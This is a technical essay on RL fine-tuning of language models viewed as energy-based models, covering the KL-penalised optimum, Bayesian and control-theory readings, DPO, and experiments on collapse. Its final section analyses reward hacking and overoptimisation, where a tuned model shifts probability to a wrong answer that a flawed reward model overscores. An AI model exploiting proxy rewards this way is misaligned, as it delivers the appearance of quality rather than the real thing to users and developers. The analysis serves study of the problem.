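# Reinforcement-learning-tuned language models as energy-based models, and what this predicts about reward fine-tuning

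## Rewards, KL penalties and energy-based models

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training large language models. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, have it answer a set of prompts, and give each answer a numerical score called the reward. They then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The standard method also reduces the reward by a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from the model it started from.

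With that penalty in place, the best possible result has an exact formula. The probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the answer's reward (first divided by a constant that sets the strength of the penalty), then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. The result is an energy-based model, the type of distribution physicists use for systems in thermal equilibrium. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) builds a theory of tuned models on this fact, though the formula itself reached the field earlier, through control theory.

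The formula describes an ideal distribution, which a real training run may not reach. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for separating the choice of that distribution from the training meant to reproduce it, because the reward that defines the distribution may fail to capture what people want, and the training may independently fail to reproduce it.

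### Distributions over whole responses

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). For example, if the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. The model therefore defines a distribution over complete responses, and most of the theory is easier to state in terms of that distribution.

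Rewards are usually assigned at that level too. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard setup, in which the complete response counts as a single action. The prompt comes from a dataset, the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and the reward r(x,y) scores the response as a whole.

The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the model's score serves as r. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies r instead. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes a typical case from mathematics, in which a program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the known solution, and returns 1 for a match and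 0 otherwise.

Two measures of distributions come up constantly. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y|x)·log π(y|x), expresses how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one response has all of it and reaches log n when n responses share it equally. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, expresses how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log( P(y) / Q(y) )

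KL(P‖Q) is never negative, is zero only when P and Q are identical, and is not symmetric. When a model should match a target distribution, KL(target‖model) is called the forward KL and KL(model‖target) the reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it becomes very large if the model almost never produces a response that is common under the target. Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so a response the model never produces adds nothing to it.

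According to Lambert, minimising forward KL, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does, tends to push a model to cover everything in the target, while minimising reverse KL lets it settle on one cluster of good responses and ignore others. This difference applies to models that cannot match the target exactly, since an exact match brings both divergences to zero.

### The objective and its optimum

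Call the model that tuning starts from the reference model, π_ref. For a prompt x, KL-penalised reward maximisation looks for the model π with the highest value of

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses that π generates. The coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of divergence from the reference model. A large β keeps the tuned model close to home and a small one leaves more room to pursue reward. Some papers, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) among them, work with the inverse, λ = 1/β, which measures how strongly the reward tilts the reference model.

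The penalty does two jobs at once. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates them with a one-line identity:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y|x)]

The KL penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a bonus for responses that were already probable under the reference model. Korbak and colleagues point out that without these bonuses, maximising reward puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They add that a perfect reward would not fix this, because nobody wants a model that can only produce one response, even if that response really is the best.

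With the penalty, the optimum is the target distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over all responses, is the number that makes the probabilities add to one. The proof is short. Take the logarithm of the definition and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log π*(y|x) − β·log π_ref(y|x) + β·log Z(x)

Put this into J, and write out the KL penalty as an average of log π − log π_ref:

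J(π) = E_π[β·log π* − β·log π_ref + β·log Z] − E_π[β·log π − β·log π_ref]

The π_ref terms cancel. Z(x) does not depend on y, so it comes out of the average, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The term β·log Z(x) does not depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from π to π*. The KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only maximiser.

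This argument uses two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, while KL(π‖π*) measures how far it still is from the optimum.

The identity means that any gain in J equals β times the reduction in KL(π‖π*), and a developer can estimate J from samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* recommends the reward minus the KL penalty as a metric for evaluating training methods for this reason. However, log Z(x) is normally intractable for a real language model, so comparing J for two models on the same prompts shows which is closer to π*, but not how far away either is.

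### Energy and the partition function

An energy-based model assigns every possible outcome a number, its energy, and makes low-energy outcomes more probable. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define it as

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

Here E(y) is the energy (not an average), and Z is again the sum of the unnormalised terms exp(−E(y)) over all y, which physicists named the partition function. When the energy also depends on a prompt x, each prompt has its own partition function, Z(x).

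To put π* in this form, set the energy to

E(x,y) = −log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β

A response has low energy if the reference model gives it high probability, if it earns a high reward, or both. Dai and Du also describe an equivalent form, the residual energy-based model, in which π_ref is a base distribution and only −r/β counts as energy. Tan and Hong use this version and stress that the form follows from the objective alone. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, have the same optimum if they maximise the same J, and so does DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

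The attraction of energies is that they are cheap to evaluate. Scoring one response takes a pass through the reference model and one call to the reward. Z(x) is another matter, since it sums over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens. For comparing two responses to the same prompt, though, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]·exp( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / β )

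Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change π*. If two responses have equal reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference model.

### A worked example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses: A and B, which are correct and earn a reward of 1, and C and D, which are wrong and earn 0. The reference model gives A a much higher probability than B, but it gives C the highest probability of all.

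| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Energy at β = 1 | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.520 | 0.909 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 0.03 | 2.51 | 0.052 | 0.091 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.383 | 0.00008 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | 0.07 | 2.66 | 0.045 | 0.00001 |

At β = 1 the reward multiplies the weights of A and B by e, about 2.718, and leaves those of C and D unchanged. The four weights become 0.815, 0.082, 0.60 and 0.07, and dividing them by their sum, Z = 1.567, gives the target. The chance of a correct answer rises from 33 per cent to 57 per cent, a modest gain for an ideal optimum. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the chance of a wrong answer falls almost to zero. Both values are realistic, since Shah and colleagues ran experiments on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

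B is one-tenth as likely as A in the reference model and in both targets. A stronger tilt moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the correct ones' relative probabilities. Total entropy rises slightly from 0.96 in the reference model to 1.00 at β = 1, because probability leaves the dominant wrong answer, and then drops to 0.31 at β = 0.1.

The objective can also rank models other than the optimum. At β = 1, the reference model itself scores 0.33, with an average reward of 0.33 and no penalty. The target scores log Z = 0.449. A model that always answers A earns the full reward of 1 but pays a penalty of −log 0.30 = 1.204, for a score of −0.204, so it does worse than no tuning at all. (Its reverse KL to the target is a finite 0.65. Its forward KL is infinite, since it never produces B, C or D.)

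At β = 0.1, the target scores 0.889 and the model that always answers A scores 0.880. The optimum is still unique and still includes B, but dropping B lowers the score by less than 0.01, so a training run could lose B completely and still come very close to the best possible score.

### Conditions for treating a trained model as π*

It is tempting to treat the answers of any tuned model as draws from π*. That reading depends on several conditions.

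- The penalty has a weight β above zero. As β shrinks towards zero, the target in the example approaches A and B at 10 to 1. At exactly zero the formula no longer applies, and every split between A and B is equally good, including all A or all B. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that practitioners do not always include an explicit penalty.
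- Z(x) is finite. A reward with an upper limit guarantees this, so a 0-or-1 check is always safe. An unbounded reward may not be. Suppose each additional token earns one point and the reference model's chance of producing a response of n tokens halves with every token. The sum then diverges for any β below about 1.44, and there is no optimal distribution, only an incentive towards ever longer text.
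- The model can represent π*. The proof allows π to be any distribution whatsoever, whereas a neural network can produce only those that some setting of its weights yields. Korbak and colleagues warn that π* may lie outside that set. Perfect training then finds the member of the set with the smallest reverse KL to π*, and here the tendency to settle on one cluster of responses can have a lasting effect.
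- The gradients are those of J. Training code cannot sum the KL penalty over all responses, so it estimates it from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that a correct estimate of the penalty's value can still give a wrong gradient. Changing the model alters both the estimate for each response and which responses come up. If the code adds the estimate directly to the training loss, automatic differentiation misses the change in which responses come up. For the simplest estimator, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, the part that remains averages to zero, so the penalty has no expected effect on the gradient at any β. The estimator that GRPO commonly places in the loss does have an effect, but its gradient is biased too.
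- Training runs until it reaches the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues remark that developers rarely train models to convergence. They regard this as a reason why tuned models stay near the reference model even without a penalty, which is plausible, but being close to π_ref is not the same as being close to π*.

Many applications also lower the sampling temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution, so the answers come from a different distribution than the one the model learned. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that real training falls short in several of these ways. The formula still holds, since it is a theorem about J, but these shortfalls limit what anyone can infer from it about a particular model.

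Even when every condition holds, the formula applies to each prompt separately. Tan and Hong derive it by requiring the probabilities to add to one for each x, and the outcome can vary a great deal between prompts at the same β. With a 0-or-1 reward, tuning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, this raises the probability of a correct answer from 33 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent for the example prompt, but to only about 2 per cent for a prompt that the reference model gets right once in a million attempts.

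The formula also does not determine how tuning on one prompt changes the answers to another. A prompt outside the training set contributes no term to the objective, so the model's behaviour on it does not affect J. Actual models use the same weights for every prompt, so an update on a mathematics problem can change how the model writes an email. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, whose developers applied reinforcement learning only to mathematics prompts at one stage and found that its abilities held up across a broad set of other tasks. The closed form of π* is equally compatible with the opposite result, so this is an empirical finding about how neural networks generalise.

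## 2017–2023: from control theory to Bayesian inference

The formula for π* comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent collects rewards and is penalized for departing from a default policy. Control theorists had studied KL control since at least 2007, mostly on small problems. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers applied the formula to sequence generation, wrote it as an energy-based model, interpreted it as Bayes' rule, and finally inverted it to express the reward in terms of the policy.

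### KL control for melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, brought KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They started from a recurrent network, a predecessor of today's language models, that had learned to predict the next note from the melodies of 30,000 songs. Its own melodies wandered and got stuck on single notes. The team wrote rewards based on a composition textbook, for things like staying in key and repeating motifs, and trained a copy of the network to maximise

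E_q[r]/c − KL(q‖p)

where p is the original network and q the new one. Multiplying by c turns this into the objective J from the previous section, with β = c.

In control terms, the tokens so far are the state and the next token is the action. Adding a token has a completely predictable effect, which removes many of the usual complications. The best policy is then

π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s)·exp(G(s,a))

where G combines the reward for token a with a value for everything that may follow it. If later rewards count in full, multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives π*.

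Jaques and colleagues also tried simply adding log p(a|s) to the reward and running ordinary Q-learning, which learns the expected future reward of each action. This keeps the bonus for probable tokens but drops the bonus for entropy, so the optimal policy always picks the single best continuation. They got varied melodies only by sampling in proportion to the exponentiated scores after training.

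Excessive repetition accounted for 63 per cent of the original network's notes. All three variants of the method brought this close to zero and raised the share of notes in a motif from 6 per cent to around 70 per cent. Listeners preferred their melodies to the original's. A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from real songs. The original model assigned that network's notes a typical probability of 0.026, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give.

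It's an early proof of concept rather than a clean test of the formula. The variant that uses the equation above most directly put 29 per cent of its notes out of key, against 0.1 per cent for the original network. The melody experiments also halved the weight of rewards with each further step, so their optimum was not exactly π*. In a second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, training drifted towards a lone nitrogen atom or long runs of carbon despite the KL term, until the team added penalties for both. In the final version, the share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 per cent, while a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

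### The value function as a partition function

The energy vocabulary came from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) trained simulated swimming and walking robots to maximise reward plus α times the entropy of their actions. This is KL control with a uniform reference policy. With n possible actions, KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π), so penalising the divergence and rewarding the entropy differ only by a constant.

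The optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α ), with V(s) = α·log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da

Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the reward and entropy the agent can expect afterwards. Haarnoja and colleagues identify −Q/α as the energy and V/α as the log of the partition function. The partition function, which makes the probabilities add to one, therefore also measures how good it is to be in state s. The same holds for a language model, where β·log Z(x) is the highest value of J that any model can reach on prompt x (0.449 in the four-response example at β = 1).

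They wanted such policies for their diversity. A robot that has learned every good way of moving forward is a better starting point for running or bounding than one that has learned a single gait. But nobody can sample directly from an arbitrary energy over continuous actions, so they had to train a second network to produce approximate samples.

### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same kind of expression from probability theory, drawing together more than a decade of scattered work. Attach to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable O, meaning "this step was optimal", and define its probability as

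p(O=1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

For this to be a probability, the reward must be zero or negative, which we can ensure by subtracting a constant. We can then choose good actions by conditioning on success, meaning O = 1 at every step. By Bayes' rule, the conditional probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward.

Levine gives all actions equal prior probability and notes that any other prior can go into the reward instead. For language models, the prior is the most interesting part. If π_ref is the prior and r/β the reward, the posterior is π*. In the four-response example at β = 1, if we subtract 1 from every reward, correct answers count as optimal with probability 1 and wrong ones with probability e⁻¹, or 0.368. Bayes' rule then gives A a posterior probability of 0.30/(0.33 + 0.67·0.368) = 0.520, the same as before.

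Conditioning on success can favor the worse action when chance affects the outcome. Suppose one action always loses 5 points, while another loses nothing one time in a hundred and 100 points otherwise. Conditioning on success favors the gamble, whose log-probability of success is about −4.6, compared with −5 for the sure loss, even though the gamble loses 99 points on average. This happens because conditioning also treats the lucky outcome as more likely than it is. Levine calls this risk-seeking and corrects it with a variational method that holds the environment's probabilities fixed and adjusts only the agent's choices. The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response, because the result of appending a token is certain. It does arise when the model calls tools or talks with a user, so the simple version of the argument needs more care in those cases.

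*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises a different objection. Reinforcement learning means learning to control an unknown system, but Levine's framing assigns no value to learning more about that system. Similarly, the formula for π* takes the reward of every possible response as given, whereas a training run learns only the rewards of the responses it samples.

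### Choosing the distribution first

In all of this work, the optimal distribution followed from the objective. Researchers at Naver Labs Europe instead started by writing down the distribution they wanted, then trained a model to sample from it.

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, start from an unnormalised score P(y), with target p(y) = P(y)/Z, and look for a model π that generates text token by token with the same distribution. Treating P(y) as a reward and maximising it would put nearly all the probability on a few sequences. They minimise the forward KL instead. Its gradient is

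∇KL(p‖π) = −E_{y∼p}[∇log π(y)]

This needs samples from p, which are usually unavailable. Importance sampling gets round the problem by drawing from some convenient distribution q and reweighting:

∇KL(p‖π) = −(1/Z)·E_{y∼q}[ (P(y)/q(y))·∇log π(y) ]

The unknown Z only rescales the step size. If q is the model itself, the update is the same as in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with P(y)/π(y) replacing the reward. Dividing by π(y) prevents collapse because a response's weight falls as the model produces it more often. When π equals p, every response has the same weight and the expected update is zero.

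Sampling from a constantly changing model made training unstable, so Parshakova and colleagues kept q fixed until the new model did better on held-out data, then replaced it. They tested the method on synthetic strings of 30 binary digits that all contained a particular pattern. With 500 training strings, the two-stage method produced the pattern about 280 times as often as an ordinary network and cut the cross-entropy by 24 per cent, to 18 per cent above the theoretical minimum. With 20,000 strings, the ordinary network learned the pattern unaided and the advantage disappeared.

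They also noted that no algorithm would help if P checked a cryptographic property that is easy to verify but infeasible to produce. The target would then be exact and quick to score, but no token-by-token model could sample from it.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. They state the desired behaviour as constraints and choose, among all distributions that satisfy them, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. If every response must pass a yes-or-no test b(y), the solution is a filter:

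p(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·b(y)

This is the reference model with the failing responses deleted and the rest scaled up. Its KL divergence from the reference model is −log of the fraction of responses that pass, which is 6.9 nats if one response in a thousand passes. If b is the reward, the RLHF formula approaches the same distribution as β shrinks. In the four-response example, the target at β = 0.1 matches it to three decimal places.

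Other requirements concern the output as a whole, for example that half of all generated biographies should be about women. For these the solution is

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( Σᵢ λᵢ·φᵢ(y) )

where each φᵢ is a feature of the text and each λᵢ a coefficient that brings the feature's average to the desired value. Statisticians call this an exponential family. With a single yes-or-no feature the coefficient has a simple solution: moving a share of 7.4 per cent to 50 per cent multiplies the odds by 12.5, so λ = log 12.5 = 2.53. With several features the λs have to be fitted together. *disco* (2023), a software toolkit for these methods, uses gradient descent, where the gradient is just the current average of each feature minus the desired one.

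A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β = 1/2.53 ≈ 0.40, would give the same target. The difference is that the developer here chooses the frequencies and computes the coefficients from them, rather than choosing β and accepting the resulting frequencies, as in RLHF. Khalifa and colleagues credit Ziegler and colleagues, who tuned GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019, with observing that the KL-penalised optimum is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). They add that for any β above zero, this optimum leaves some probability on responses that fail the test.

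### What the experiments on GPT-2 found

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments with pass-or-fail requirements, such as including a given word or receiving a particular label from a classifier. They compared their method with REINFORCE on the plain reward, REINFORCE with the target's own score P(y) as the reward, and Ziegler's method, which is PPO with a KL penalty.

The samples for "very positive" text show the differences best. With P(y) as the reward, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, a thank-you for supporting local journalism. PPO with the KL penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times and a second sentence 3,560 times. Plain REINFORCE produced strings like "high quality performance high quality performance". The listed samples from the distributional method were ordinary sentences that each occurred once.

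The objective was sound, but PPO training collapsed to a policy that can't be π*. Responses with equal reward keep their relative probabilities under π*, so one sentence could make up 44 per cent of the output only if it already made up at least 44 per cent of GPT-2's own very positive text. The distributional method's target preserves the same proportions, and samples from that method show no sign of such a sentence.

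Averaged over all 17 experiments, PPO earned slightly more reward than the distributional method, but it was less diverse and much less stable. The distributional method never got all of its samples to pass the filter. To find out why, Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 or so that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them in the ordinary way. These texts were exact samples from the target distribution. When the model predicted held-out examples best, only 56 per cent of its outputs contained the word, and further training led it to memorise the data. So it can be hard to train a small model to imitate a simple filter, even with exact samples.

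The experiments with biographies also moved in the right direction and stopped short:

| Requirement | Before | Desired | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The first row is from one experiment, and the other four rows are from another that imposed all four requirements at once. Some of the shortfall may have arisen before the second stage, the training. Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting the λs once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single share allows an error of up to ten percentage points. The target for the first row may therefore have encoded only about 40 per cent women before training began.

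### The Bayesian reading of RLHF

KL-penalised training was standard in RLHF by 2022, but Korbak and colleagues thought that few people understood why the penalty was used. A common practical explanation was that the text degenerates without it. Korbak and colleagues list reports of this degeneration in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code, and attribute it to the objective itself, because plain reward maximisation has a degenerate optimum.

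Their alternative applies control as inference to whole responses. The probability that a response from the reference model counts as optimal is

p(O=1) = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) = Z

By the identity from the previous section, J(π)/β is lower than log Z by KL(π‖π*). Statisticians call J(π)/β the evidence lower bound. Adjusting π to raise it is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior distribution. Here π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which KL-penalised reinforcement learning approximates.

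The Bayesian interpretation is exact when r(y) is the log of the probability that a reader finds y inoffensive and β = 1. In that case, π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on a reader having found the text inoffensive. With β = 0.1, that probability is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all found the text inoffensive. β therefore sets how much evidence the reward counts as, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine the right amount. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

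The paper's more useful contribution is to separate choosing a target distribution (modelling) from approximating it (inference). Inference can be done by tuning the weights, but also by rejection sampling, which draws a response from the reference model, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. The accepted responses follow π* exactly, without any training. In the four-response example, this takes an average of 1.7 drafts per answer at β = 1 and 3 at β = 0.1. For the prompt that the reference model gets right once in a million attempts, it takes over 21,000 drafts at β = 0.1. Training does the computation in advance for all later use, but the resulting model only approximates π*.

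Modelling and inference can each fail in their own ways. In modelling, annotators often disagree about the preferences behind a reward. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68 and 72 per cent between annotators in two well-known RLHF projects. The journalism sentences in the GPT-2 experiment came from a failure of inference, so a better classifier wouldn't have prevented them.

They also acknowledge that their account takes the reward model as given and does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

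### Did the penalty or the reward make RLHF work?

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They use a form of argument from neuropsychology called double dissociation. They argue that reinforcement learning leads to degenerate text without divergence minimisation, while divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning, as in the method of Khalifa and colleagues. They cite *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) for the claim that this method is not itself a form of reinforcement learning. It minimises forward KL, which averages over the target's responses and so is not an expected reward under the model. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

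The GPT-2 experiments support both halves. REINFORCE with P(y) as reward is a particularly good comparison because it used the same target score as the distributional method but maximised it. It ended up producing one sentence repeated 10,000 times.

But the argument doesn't account for PPO with a KL penalty, which was tested in the same experiments. It minimises a divergence, the reverse KL to π*, yet in the positive-sentiment experiment it put 80 per cent of its output on two sentences. So minimising a divergence isn't enough to prevent collapse. The direction of the divergence, the algorithm and the stability of training seem to matter at least as much.

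The claim that the reward is dispensable also has a logical problem. Maximising penalised reward is the same problem as minimising the divergence from π*, and π* is defined using the reward. Without the reward, the target is π_ref, which requires no training and improves nothing. The dissociation shows only that something must keep the distribution from collapsing.

The main evidence against the broad conclusion came later, from RLVR. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) dropped the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The first half of the double dissociation predicts that this change would produce degenerate text, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students.

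One likely reason it didn't is the reward. Repeating a stock phrase can satisfy a sentiment classifier but won't solve a competition problem. Another likely reason is the task. In mathematics, a model that gives the same correct solution every time gets full marks. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that collapse matters less where people want a single best output, as arguably in translation, but they reply that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. DAPO did run into falling entropy, and Yu and colleagues had to loosen a limit on how quickly unlikely tokens could gain probability because the model's output otherwise narrowed too early.

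A weaker version of the argument holds for open-ended text with a learned reward, where something has to preserve the spread of the reference model and the KL penalty gives a principled target that does so. The argument is wrong, or at least much too strong, as a general explanation of why reinforcement learning improves language models.

### Reading a reward off a model

The earlier papers all derived a distribution from a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse by solving the formula for the reward, as in the proof of the closed form: the reward of a response is β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus β·log Z(x).

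RLHF normally fits its reward model on the assumption that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt appears here, so log Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training, π, gives a loss for each pair of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l:

L = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

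Developers can minimise this loss directly on a dataset of comparisons, without sampling from the model during training. Updates are largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting.

In the four-response example with β = 1, tuning raises the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.520, a log-ratio of 0.55, and lowers that of C from 0.60 to 0.383, a log-ratio of −0.45. Subtracting the log-ratios gives 1, the true difference in reward between A and C. The inversion can't recover the absolute rewards without log Z.

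The inversion works for any model that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref, so each such model is the exact optimum for some reward. Calling a tuned model an energy-based model is therefore nearly trivial, unless the reward in the energy is the one used in training. For the collapsed PPO model, the inversion would assign the journalism sentence a very large reward, although the classifier gave it the same score of 1 as any other very positive sentence.

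The loss has two weaknesses that the derivation does not show. If the data contain only one judgment per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so no finite gap minimizes it and β no longer holds the model near π_ref. The loss also depends only on that gap, so it can fall even as both responses become less probable and the lost probability moves to text that nobody has compared.

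### RLHF as conditioning

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) applied the Bayesian result to AI safety. They wanted to get useful work from models that only predict what text would appear under given circumstances, by choosing those circumstances, usually through a prompt. They hoped that such predictors would be safer than systems that pursue goals, which raised the question of what RLHF does to a predictor. If the tuned model is a posterior, it is still a predictor, now conditioned on its output scoring well. They called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

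The hypothesis is true of π* in the sense that π* is the distribution of the reference model's responses, conditional on acceptance in rejection sampling. But this holds for any reward with an upper bound, however strange, so in this sense the hypothesis rules out very little. It becomes informative when the condition is recognisable, such as "a careful expert wrote this".

Hubinger and colleagues presented the idea as a hypothesis, with caveats. The equivalence concerns the ideal solution of the penalised objective, and real training might produce something other than a conditioned predictor, including a system that pursues goals. Even if the hypothesis holds, the developer never writes the condition down as they would in a prompt, because RLHF leaves it implicit in thousands of ratings. The conditions "a careful expert wrote this" and "someone who knows what raters like wrote this" could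 fit the same ratings equally well but lead to quite different answers on a prompt that no rater has seen.

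## 2022–2026: what the formula predicts about reward hacking

The reward in π* is nearly always a proxy for a quality that developers want but cannot compute directly, such as the accuracy of a summary. Some responses score well without having that quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains proxy reward through such responses, and overoptimisation when proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, these are failures of modelling, so even a model that matched π* perfectly would show them, and the formula ought to predict when they occur.

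### When a stronger tilt lowers true reward

Fix a prompt, write r(y) for the proxy reward and v(y) for the true reward, and let λ = 1/β. As λ rises from zero, the targets

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ)

trace a path that starts at the reference model. The derivative of log Z(λ) is the average proxy reward, E_λ[r], so

d log π_λ(y)/dλ = r(y) − E_λ[r]

A response gains probability as long as its reward is above the current average. Multiplying by π_λ(y)·v(y) and summing over responses gives the rate of change of true reward:

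d E_λ[v]/dλ = E_λ[v·(r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(v, r)

If v is the proxy, the right-hand side is a variance, so a stronger tilt never lowers proxy reward. True reward rises as long as its covariance with the proxy is positive, and overoptimisation begins where that covariance turns negative. The relevant covariance is the one under the tilted model, which can differ a lot from the one under the reference model.

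In a variant of the four-response example, D is still wrong, but a flaw in the reward model gives it a proxy reward of 3.

| β | Average proxy reward | Share of correct answers | Share of D | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.54 | 0.330 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.373 | 0.215 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.309 | 0.484 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.79 | 0.078 | 0.903 | 2.13 |

Here the covariance equals the share of correct answers times (1 − E_λ[r]), because every correct answer earns 1. It falls to zero when the average proxy reward reaches 1, at β ≈ 2.06. Until then, the tilt takes probability mostly from C. At higher β, correct answers earn less than the average reward and lose probability to D.

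Under the reference model, the proxy and the truth have a correlation of 0.39. A developer who tested the reward on ordinary samples would conclude that it was informative, which is true for those samples. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats reward hacking as the breakdown of this kind of correlation. In its traffic example, the hacking policy makes cars stop indefinitely on the on-ramp, which human drivers rarely do, so a correlation measured on normal driving is a poor guide to that policy.

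*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible courses for true reward: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. It also gives a method for finding the turning point from samples that have both a proxy score and a true score.

Their theorem that true reward has at most one turning point, whatever bounded form it takes, is too strong. If we add a fifth response to the example, a correct one with a proxy reward of 10 and a reference probability of one in a million, the share of correct answers climbs to 0.37, drops to 0.28 and climbs again, to 0.94 at β = 0.5. For a tilt, the claim holds if true reward, as a function of proxy reward, has a single peak or a single trough. Otherwise, further tilting may still help after the first decline.

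### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

The divergence of π_λ from the reference model is λ·E_λ[r] − log Z(λ), and its derivative is λ·Var_λ(r). For a small tilt the variance stays close to its starting value σ², so proxy reward rises by about λσ² while the KL reaches about λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

gain in reward ≈ σ·√(2·KL)

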